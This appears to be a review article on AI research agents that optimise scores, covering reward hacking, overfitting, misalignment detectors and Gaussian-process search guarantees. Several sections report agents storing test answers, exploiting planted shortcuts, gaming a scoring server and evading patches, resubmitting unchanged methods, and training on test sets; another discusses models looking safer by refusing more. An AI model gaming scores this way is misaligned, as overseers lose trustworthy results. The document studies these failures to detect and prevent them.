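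On synthetic test functions, where the agent had no domain knowledge to use, Sara performed about as well as Ax, an established Bayesian optimisation package, over ten seeds. Centaur and LLAMBO did much worse, and sometimes worse than random sampling. When the agents tuned neural networks and were given a description of the task, Sara and LLAMBO started well, but their final results were very similar to Ax's. The surrogate therefore made the agent reliable where it had no useful knowledge, and the agent's knowledge gave the search a faster start, but neither produced a clearly better final configuration in the tuning task. Centaur's poor results on the synthetic functions also suggest that its success on Karpathy's task depended on what the language model knew about transformers, although each group again found its own method best.

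How much Sara benefits from the surrogate depends on when she trusts it. The diagnostics in lenz include a cross-validated R², which measures how closely predictions follow the actual scores. A surrogate with a high R² can still be poorly calibrated and understate its uncertainty. In a few early experiments, the agent also recorded predicted scores as if they were measurements, which fed the surrogate's errors back into its own data. Brunzema and colleagues added an explicit prohibition against this to the instructions.

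This kind of surrogate needs a list of named settings to interpolate between, but a search over arbitrary edits to a program has no such list.

### From choosing settings to changing how the score arises

A search over 14 settings can exploit only the errors that those settings can reach. It can still find an exploit, as it did with the cartwheeling cheetah, but developers can at least plot the score against each setting and look for oddities. An agent that edits code can change any step between the data and the score that developers have not frozen, including what the program learns from, what it stores and how it produces its answers. A read-only evaluation file protects the calculation of the score but not its inputs, so a table of stored answers can get the same score as a better learning method.

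Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes what happens when such a system runs for a long time. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the task to the finished result. The system returns the trajectory with the highest score, and the relevant gap is

|score of the trajectory − true quality of its result|

The more trajectories the system ranks, the more likely the winner's score is to overstate its quality. Akhbari calls this the overfitting tax. Spreading the same number of evaluations over more generations of an evolutionary search does not necessarily lower the tax, because it depends on the total number of evaluations.

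The tax includes the optimiser's curse, in which luck gradually raises the best score as the number of trajectories, N, grows, but a single rare exploit can raise it by a large amount at once. Suppose that 1% of trajectories exploit a flaw in the score, independently of one another, and that these always outscore the rest. The winner is then an exploit with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 10% for 10 trajectories, 63% for 100 and 94% for 288, the number of five-minute runs in a day. The danger may be greater than this in a loop like Karpathy's, because the agent builds later edits on whatever it has kept.

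Akhbari makes a conceptual argument and runs no experiment, but cites exploits found in working systems, including Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. Two experiments show that how often agents exploit a score depends heavily on the task.

### Stored answers in a recitation checker

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to part of a working product. This part is a program that receives an automatic transcript of someone reciting the Quran and has to identify the verses and divide the transcript between them. It must also reject recordings that are not recitations. The score is the sum of the error rates for identification, division and rejection, so lower is better. An empty program scores 2.0. The agents wrote an algorithm from scratch instead of tuning a model.

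Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) each made three runs of at most an hour or 30 experiments. In the first study, the agents could see the 258 recordings that determined the score, and the error reports included the correct answers. All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078 and no verse numbers written into its code. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, with 19 to 41 verse numbers in each final program, mostly answers to particular recordings. Askarbekuly and colleagues call Claude Code's pattern a generalizer and Codex's a metric-maximizer.

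The second study used 107 held-out recordings, which both agents were told about. It also removed the answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's final programs no longer contained stored answers.

| Average score in the second study | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

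Codex's total on the held-out recordings was worse because of a single mistake. Only two of these recordings were not recitations, so missing one added 0.5 to one run's score. On the other two components, Codex's algorithm was better and more consistent than Claude Code's. The researchers, who fixed their hypotheses before the second study, had expected that Codex's work would not transfer, but the result went against this. The long push for a lower score was wasteful, but it did no visible harm to the general part of the program.

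In the paper's conclusion, the researchers attribute the end of the memorisation to one paragraph of disclosure. Their analysis is more careful, because four things changed at once, and removing the answers from the error reports left little to memorise. They also acknowledge that three runs per agent on one task cannot establish a lasting trait, and note that an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, had recorded explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code.

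The best agent-written program has since replaced a hand-built one in the product. It scored 0.079 on held-out data, against 0.760 for the hand-built program (lower is better). The paper describes this as about ten times better, but 0.5 of the hand-built program's score comes from one missed rejection. On identification and division alone, the scores are 0.079 and 0.26, which makes the agent-written program about three times better.

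### Planted shortcuts

The researchers found the stored answers by inspecting the code. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) instead planted shortcuts in advance in *BAITBENCH*, so they knew what to look for. An agent has to write a program that predicts a target from a table of data, and it can see its score on a public test set. A hidden test set lacks the shortcut.

In the first of the three tasks, many rows come from the same source, such as a user or a device. The target for a row from source e is

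y = β · x + b_e + noise

where x holds 50 features and b_e is an offset peculiar to that source. An agent can learn β and predict from the features, or it can look up the average target of each source in the training data. The lookup also captures b_e, which improves the public score. The hidden test contains only new sources, for which there is nothing to look up. In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no program can honestly do better than 50% accuracy.

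Seven agents each worked on 180 versions of these tasks. Two language models that could see the hidden scores judged every run and classed 57.1% as reward hacking. The rates were 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Rates by agent ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Half of the runs included an extra rule warning against such shortcuts. The overall rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference. Its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged.

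The figure without the rule is hard to interpret. The judges were told to count a run as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led the program to a misspecified score. Averaging past targets by user is a standard technique that works well if the same users return, and without the rule the agents had no reason to expect only new users. The 54.0% is stronger evidence because the instructions in those runs ruled out the shortcuts. A third judge, from a model family not used for the agents, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

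These are small synthetic tasks, each with a known shortcut, so the rates do not apply to real research. Prasad and colleagues also ran the original autoresearch loop with five agents and saw no cheating, even when they added pressure or set unattainable targets, but they made only a few runs and did not repeat them. When they removed the explicit prohibitions from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents improve a small language model after pretraining, agents cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test set.

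The detailed instructions in Karpathy's autoresearch task, and its requirement to log every experiment, may keep agents closer to scientific practice. Logging seemed to stop the cheating in three PostTrainBench runs, but this effect did not reappear in the planted tasks. Asking agents in those tasks to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made almost no difference: 56.3% of runs were classed as reward hacking with the request and 55.6% without it. Agents may also cheat less on autoresearch because an agent always has more legitimate adjustments to try.

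### Checking a winner against seed noise

Even a legitimate edit may achieve a record score by luck. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built a three-part check for this, which they call a credibility layer, into a loop that develops control programs for spacecraft. In that loop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the settings for training a neural network to imitate an optimal controller.

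First, it trains a fixed baseline configuration with ten seeds, which gives a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ. It then retrains the leading configurations with ten fresh seeds and accepts one with mean μ only if

m = (μ₀ − μ) / σ ≥ 2

for a score where lower is better, and if every run respects the safety constraints. Finally, it resets each changed setting to its default in turn to find out which changes mattered.

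In the first problem, a spacecraft has to reach a target and is scored on its average final distance from the target. The baseline missed by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The agent's accepted configuration missed by 0.101 metres, a margin of 15.0. In the second problem, the spacecraft must also avoid a forbidden zone, and the margin was 5.2.

Retraining changed the chosen configuration both times. In the second problem, the best single run scored 0.33 with a network 128 units wide, but that configuration averaged 0.61 over fresh seeds. A network 256 units wide had a better average, 0.38, and replaced it.

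The large margins show that the agent improved on a weak baseline. They are less informative about choices between good configurations, because σ is the baseline's standard deviation. In the first problem, four of the nine changed settings seemed to make no difference when Jain and Linares reset them one at a time, but resetting all four together raised the miss distance from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. That increase is a third of the baseline's standard deviation, but 13 times the tuned configuration's, which was 0.007 metres. Measuring the noise again near the tuned configuration would make the check much more sensitive.

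Each result also comes from a single run of the agent, so the variation between runs is unknown. Jain and Linares' agent could change only the listed settings, so it could not store answers. If an agent could edit the code freely, a program with stored answers would easily pass the check, because it would score equally well with every seed.

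## Searching for training methods that pass alignment tests

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have used agents like those in autoresearch to look for alignment training methods, which are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. A language model again replaces the fitted surrogate and chooses what to try next based on past results, so the search has no surrogate error (μ − y) to exploit and no stated uncertainty to check for calibration. Measurement error (y − f) and specification error (f − G) remain, and these experiments are evidence only about those two.

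An agent can also see the training log as well as the score. If a run fails because its gradients exploded, an agent can read the log, lower the learning rate and try again, while an evolutionary search that uses only the result may abandon the idea. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, though their evidence comes from development runs that they did not validate at full scale. Unlike a Gaussian process, an agent can also use this access to learn how the score is produced.

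### Weak teachers and strong students

Their experiment, published in April 2026, concerns a problem that developers expect to face when models become more capable than the people supervising them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a small-scale version. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and let it label data for a larger one. They then train the larger model on those imperfect labels and see how much of its ability comes through. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), for which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

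PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the student's, and "strong ceiling" is what the student would reach if trained on correct labels. For example, if accuracy is 60% for the teacher, 75% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. In the 2023 work, the PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students on standard language tasks, but only about 0.1 for reward modelling.

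Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

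The comparison was uneven because the humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues had removed the test labels from the agents' working environment, but they acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore an incumbent's score and is subject to the optimiser's curse.

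Luck cannot explain most of the gain. If the test set has 1,000 examples and the teacher and ceiling accuracies are 60% and 80%, as above, the standard error of a 75% accuracy is 1.4 percentage points, or 0.07 in PGR. The best-scoring of 100 equally good methods would then score about 0.17 above its true PGR, far less than the rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

The agents also gamed the evaluation in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the team detected and disqualified those entries. The agents found new ways around patches to the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers concluded that future work should test such methods on entirely separate datasets.

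The team tested two of the methods on new datasets for judging mathematical answers and computer code. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker there. The team allowed hyperparameter tuning on the new datasets but no changes to the methods, so selection may have slightly affected the transfer scores too.

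### The attempt on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

That method treats the teacher's label as noisy evidence and combines it with the student's own initial preference by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student favors response A at odds of 4 to 1, and a teacher who is right 70% of the time picks B. The combined odds for A are 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, so the training label becomes A, with 63% confidence, instead of the teacher's B. If the student has no initial preference, the odds for A are 0.43 and the label follows the teacher. Sonnet 4's initial preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The team measured them with a single forced choice between A and B, and suspects a richer way of asking would work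 better.

Accounts differ on which method was tested in production. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. The technical report says the tested method had a PGR of 0.78. If that is right, nobody has yet published a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

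### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. The ten failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submitted the model for scoring.

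The search maximised the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap closed:

closed = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, the geometric mean. If it closes nothing on one benchmark, its score is zero, so a method cannot win by improving only one. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw their test questions. The rules prohibited training on benchmark data or on answers written by stronger models, and a monitor read the code before each run.

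For each failure, the researchers withheld one more benchmark from the agents. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Finally, they applied each chosen method to a larger model.

| Alignment failure | Gap closed on the visible benchmarks | What was new in the withheld benchmark | Larger model |
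|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | Other incentives to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another privacy law | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same set | 4.7× |
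| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises over several turns | 2× |

The model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The trained models also did better in the audits for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

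Chen and colleagues chose the methods for the audits and the larger models by comparing the leading candidates' scores on the withheld benchmark. As they acknowledge, this made the benchmark a validation set, and Petri served as the test. The choice probably inflated the withheld-benchmark scores only slightly. Their benchmarks have about 200 questions on average, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 3.2 points, and the best of three equally good candidates would score about 2.7 points too high.

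### People against agents

For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method outscored the best human proposal on all seven. On the four failures where a human proposal passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents overtook it after 8.6 hours on average.

In Anthropic's example, deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, and the human proposals closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the winning methods from long searches, while the human figure averages single attempts that nobody could revise. When Anthropic compares the best method from each group, the agents' method is 20% ahead. Both rely mainly on training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally. Chen and colleagues do not treat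 the agents' and humans' results as directly comparable, and they note that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

The result shows that agents can produce and test many plausible methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150 for a researcher. It is weaker evidence about whether agents or researchers have better ideas. Starting from a human proposal made no difference to agents' final scores, but those agents were free to abandon the proposal and had the same literature survey as the others.

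### How much cheating the monitor found

After the runs, a monitor reviewed the record of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%, as cheating attempts. In two-thirds of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but no flagged attempt became a reported method.

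The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on each flagged record and also powered the agents, so the monitor and the agents could share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

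### What withheld tests can and cannot show

A gain on a withheld test shows that a method does more than fit the questions or the format of the visible tests. Such a gain is not guaranteed, as Chen and colleagues showed by giving agents only one benchmark to improve. In a search for defences against prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used in the search. On two others from the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. In similar searches on jailbreaks, the winning methods' average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

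The prompt-injection winner also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study withholds for that failure. Someone who checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised well. A method can therefore pass one withheld test and still fail other tests of the same behaviour, so passing several different tests is much more convincing.

Withheld tests also show how much of a rise in benchmark score reflects real improvement. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking for two of the failures. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 (lower is safer), a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Methods near the middle achieved most of the audited improvement, although benchmark scores kept rising to the top of the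 ranking. The visible benchmarks may be unable to guide further improvement, or such small models may have little room left to improve. With four methods audited for each failure, the data could also fit slow but steady improvement.

The coverage of a withheld test depends on how the researchers chose it. Each withheld benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. For deception, that mechanism is contradicting one's own belief under pressure, so the results do not show whether a model lies when instructed to. Testing on a different distribution detects an exploit only if the change removes what the exploit relies on. In the April study, ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also did well on test questions from a different distribution, because those questions contained the same patterns.

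Even a well-chosen test can miss rare failures. In a separate set of searches, Chen and colleagues audited each model with 548 conversations. A model that misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000 has a 58% chance of showing no misbehavior in an audit of that size. The searches also had no score to improve for failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a title that better reflects this limit. That version adds that the researchers did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

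The capability check had a similar weakness. It rejected a method only if there was very clear evidence of a decline on one of three benchmarks, so it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is within its margin of error, but if the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. The changes are not fully independent, since the runs share test questions and some share a starting model, but the methods probably still made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

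### Selecting with a misalignment detector, or training on it

Developers can use a test for misalignment to reject finished models, or they can add it to the training objective. A 2025 forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that rejecting models is a good idea but training against the test is doomed. The post assumes that for every misaligned model that fails the test, there is another misaligned model with similar weights that passes. Gradient descent on the test can then hide the problem with only a small change to the weights. If developers instead discard each failing model and train a new one from another randomly chosen idea, the test does not influence what they produce.

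If training runs are selected at random, Bayes' rule gives the share of passing models that are misaligned. Suppose half of all training runs produce a misaligned model, the detector misses 10% of misaligned models, and 90% of aligned models pass. Out of 100 runs, 45 aligned and 5 misaligned models pass, so 10% of the passing models are misaligned. If the search drifts towards runs whose misaligned models the detector misses 60% of the time, 30 misaligned models pass instead of 5.

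| | Misaligned runs missed | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10% | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Search that has drifted | 60% | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Detector fully defeated | 100% | 45 | 50 | 53% |

The developers would see more models pass, 75 instead of 50, and might take this for progress.

A response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also make more of the models aligned. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

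odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

In the example, random selection gives 0.9/0.1 × 1, or odds of 9 to 1. If training on the detector makes it useless, so that every misaligned model passes, the first factor falls to 0.9. Training then beats random selection only if it raises the odds before the test above 10 to 1, meaning more than 91% of runs are aligned. To beat a search that has drifted to a miss rate of 60%, training needs only more than 62.5% of runs to be aligned. The response suggests that early training on a test could have such an effect if a model's values form early and then stick. Neither the response nor the original post offers an experiment.

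Both calculations also treat the runs as independent, but ideas from the same research community may succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 90% of ideas working, or hard, with 10% working. Half of all runs are still misaligned on average, and a model that passes on the first attempt has a 10% chance of being misaligned. But each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. If one model has failed, the next one to pass has a 26% chance of being misaligned, and after three failures the chance is 48%. The original post's author agrees that selection helps only when some ideas work and others do not.

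Even without drift, selection is less effective when few models are aligned. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Combining several detectors would help if they missed different models. Discarded runs are also expensive for large models, so the response recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas work, then using the better ideas in the final run.

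### Why adaptive search lies in between

Hyperparameter searches and research agents use earlier test results to choose their next attempt, so the test influences which models they produce. The influence is weaker than in training, where the gradient shows at every step how each weight should change to pass the test. A search gets only a few numbers after each completed run and must infer what raised them. The original post concedes that real validation works this way, and that developers usually look for the highest score instead of any passing one. It still considers validation closer to random selection than to gradient descent, because overfitting to validation data has been a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

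The share of passing models that are misaligned depends on what the search learns from the scores. Suppose the search only makes close variants of models that passed, and each variant inherits its parent's alignment or misalignment, along with any ability to evade the detector. If 45 aligned and 5 misaligned models pass in the first 100 runs, the next 100 contain 90 aligned models and 10 misaligned ones. The detector now misses all the misaligned models, but their share of those that pass rises only from 10% to 11%, because the search has also made alignment more common. Reaching the 40% in the table requires that half of the runs are still misaligned and that the search has found changes that make detectable misalignment undetectable.

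Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* takes an intermediate position, arguing that researchers can develop remedies by iterating against a detector, or even by training against it, and that this is more useful the more robust the detector is. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether iterating differs from optimising, since either could leave misalignment that the detector no longer finds. They differ in degree, because ten pass-or-fail results reveal little about a detector's weaknesses, whereas thousands of detailed scores may reveal a lot.

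Chen and colleagues' study illustrates how strongly selection alone can favor methods that exploit a proxy. In two searches on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents worked for a week to improve ten kinds of safety at once. The searches used the Petri audit as the score, although it had been the independent test in the main experiments. Since a model can look safer by refusing more requests, a check rejected any model that refused harmless requests clearly more often than the untrained model did. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while the highest-scoring rejected method scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejections in that search, 69 involved excessive refusals.

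Both winners only just passed this check, which used a scale where 1 means no excessive refusal. The check rejected a smaller model if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.024, and the smaller winner's interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071. The larger winner met its own limit with 0.001 to spare. These are tiny amounts of excessive refusal, and the check prevented much larger ones. But choosing methods by their results was enough to bring both searches to the check's limit, even though no model had trained directly on it.

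## When surrogate-guided search is reliable

The agents that searched for alignment methods had no guarantee of coming close to the best method available. Such guarantees exist for searches guided by a Gaussian process, but they depend on conditions that real tuning only partly meets, and they apply to the score, not the target objective. Below, higher scores are better.

### The regret guarantee

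Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a search rule named GP-UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In each round it runs the configuration with the largest

μ(x) + w · s(x)

where μ is the surrogate's prediction, s its standard deviation and w the confidence width. MixAtlas chose its data mixtures by a rule of this form. In GP-UCB the width grows slowly with the number of runs.

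The regret of a run is the best possible true score minus the run's own true score f(x). If the best configuration would reach 92% accuracy and a run reaches 90%, its regret is 2 points. The cumulative regret R_T is the sum of the regrets over T runs. The best configuration tried is at least as good as the average one, so its regret is at most R_T / T. Developers cannot observe regret, because they don't know the best possible score.

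Information gain measures how much a set of runs reduces the uncertainty about f. For a Gaussian process it is ½ ln det(I + K/σ²), where K is the matrix of correlations between the configurations and σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the surrogate's prior standard deviation for the true scores. With σ = 0.1, the first run gains 2.31. A second run adds only 0.34 if it repeats the same configuration, 1.52 if its configuration has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, and 2.31 if the two are uncorrelated. The largest information gain possible from T runs is written γ_T.

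For a finite set of configurations, Srinivas and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ √(C · T · w² · γ_T) for every T, with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

where w is the width at round T. For common smooth kernels (the kernel is the formula for the correlations), γ_T grows more slowly than T, so the average regret goes to zero.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that f(x) is always within w · s(x) of the prediction. Let x* be the best configuration and x_t the one the search runs. The search picked the largest upper limit, so the upper limit at x_t is at least the one at x*, which is at least f(x*). The true score at x_t is at most 2w · s(x_t) below its own upper limit. Therefore

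f(x*) − f(x_t) ≤ 2w · s(x_t)

A run can have large regret only where the surrogate is uncertain, and a run there yields a lot of information. Since the total information is limited, only a limited number of runs can have large regret.

The bound is still too loose to be useful at ordinary budgets. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and an information gain of 20 after 100 runs, the theorem's width is 6.2 standard deviations, and the bound on average regret is 3.6 times the spread of true scores. Picking configurations at random would give an average regret of at most about 3.2 times that spread. Srinivas and colleagues themselves got better results after dividing w² by five. The theorem is more useful as a list of conditions a search must meet to keep improving than as a forecast of the incumbent's quality.

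### What the guarantee assumes

The surrogate's kernel has to match the smoothness of the function f. In one version of the theorem, f is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the search uses. In another, f is a fixed function with a bounded norm, meaning that it can be built from kernel-shaped bumps with limited total weight. Neither version includes the other, because random draws are rougher than any function with a finite norm.

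The regret bound is larger for fixed functions than for random draws. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), the cumulative regret of GP-UCB grows at most like √(γ_T · T) for random draws and like γ_T · √T for fixed functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets the smoothness, the best growth rate for γ_T quoted in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) is about T^(d/(2ν + d)), where d is the number of hyperparameters. At that rate, the fixed-function bound on average regret shrinks only if d is less than 2ν. With ν = 2.5, that allows at most four hyperparameters, and the language-model benchmark of Ferreira and colleagues had 14. This bound therefore doesn't guarantee that average regret would shrink on that benchmark, though the search may still do well there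 and a sharper proof may exist.

The theorem for randomly drawn functions assumes normal noise of known size. The theorem for fixed functions allows any bounded noise that averages zero given the search so far. Variation between random seeds fits this second assumption reasonably well. The error from a shared validation set does not average out, so the guarantee covers only the score on that set, and overtuning can still occur. If developers set the noise standard deviation σ ten times too low, the surrogate's intervals at a configuration they have repeated several times are about ten times too narrow.

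The inequality requires confidence intervals wide enough to contain f at both x_t and x*, even though the search may never have run a trial at x*.

**Continued evaluation.** The bound 2w · s(x_t) falls only because each run returns a real score that reduces the uncertainty. A fixed dataset provides no new scores, and good predictions elsewhere do not replace them. Qian and colleagues cite a theorem about maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. From a reasonable number of samples, a learner can predict the coverage of nearly every choice to within 1%. A simple greedy method that can query exact values always gets at least 63% of the best coverage, but no algorithm that uses only the samples can guarantee any fixed fraction of it.

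### Functions the surrogate cannot represent

Bogunovic and Krause ask what remains of the guarantee when no function in the surrogate's class matches f exactly. Let ε be the distance from f to the closest function in the class, measured at the configuration where they differ most. Their bound on cumulative regret has an additional term of order

ε · T · √γ_T

Per run this is ε · √γ_T, which does not shrink as the search goes on.

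An example proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Let f be zero everywhere except at a single point, where it equals ε. The zero function is smooth and lies within ε of f. A search over a continuous range will almost surely never hit the point, so the best value it finds is zero and its regret is ε.

In tuning problems, performance often drops abruptly, for example at the model size where training runs out of memory. Any continuous surrogate must be wrong by at least half the size of the drop on one side of it. If developers record a crash as an accuracy of zero and the neighbouring configurations score 90%, ε is at least 45 points. Developers can model the probability of a crash separately, which leaves the surrogate a much smoother function to fit.

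Developers who know ε can widen the intervals to account for it. Bogunovic and Krause show that the misfit shifts the prediction after t runs by at most ε · √t / σ standard deviations, and they add this amount to w. With ε at 1% of the spread in scores and σ = 0.1, the extra width is one standard deviation after 100 runs and two after 400.

Usually ε is unknown, and the proof for ordinary GP-UCB then fails because it needs the uncertainty at the best configuration to shrink, but the search may not sample there. This doesn't necessarily mean that GP-UCB fails on every misspecified problem. Bogunovic and Krause's alternative works in episodes, each twice as long as the last. Within an episode, it runs the candidate with the greatest uncertainty, regardless of predicted score. At the end of the episode, it discards every candidate whose upper limit is below another candidate's lower limit, then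 starts the next episode with a fresh surrogate. The method may discard the best configuration, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good, and its bound has the same form without requiring knowledge of ε.

*Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the surrogate's distribution and runs the configuration where that function peaks.

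### Kernel settings estimated from the same runs

The theorems take the kernel's settings as given, but in practice search software estimates them from the runs so far. The most important settings are the overall scale of variation in scores and the length-scales, which set how far apart two configurations can be before their scores are nearly unrelated.

Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that a search using expected improvement on noiseless scores may never find the optimum if the surrogate's scale is estimated by maximum likelihood. For any probability below 1, there is a smooth function on which, with at least that probability, the best result found never comes within a fixed distance of the optimum.

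The maximum-likelihood estimate of the scale is R/√n, where n is the number of runs and R measures how rough the data look. R never exceeds the true function's norm, so the estimate tends to zero as n grows. Suppose R stays at 1 and the surrogate predicts that an unexplored region is 0.3 worse than the incumbent. After 4 runs, the standard deviation there is 0.5 and the expected improvement is 0.084. After 100 runs, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the expected improvement is 0.00004, about 2,200 times lower, even though none of the runs were in that region.

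Bull restores convergence by using R itself as the scale. Making a small share of the choices at random also restores it. Neither change makes a high-dimensional search fast. With fixed surrogate settings and a smooth kernel, his worst-case bound for expected improvement shrinks like n^(−1/d) after n runs with d hyperparameters, so halving it with 14 hyperparameters takes 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times as many runs. Random runs can also miss the good region. If that region covers a tenth of the range in each of two settings, and the other settings don't matter, 25 random runs have a 22% chance of reaching it.

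Length-scales cause a similar problem. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, describe a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. Runs along the straight part suggest a very smooth function, so the estimated length-scales come out too long and the confidence intervals miss the bump. Averaging over many plausible length-scales did not help, because nearly all of them were too long. Accuracy as a function of the learning rate could easily look like this, with a long gentle slope and a narrow peak.

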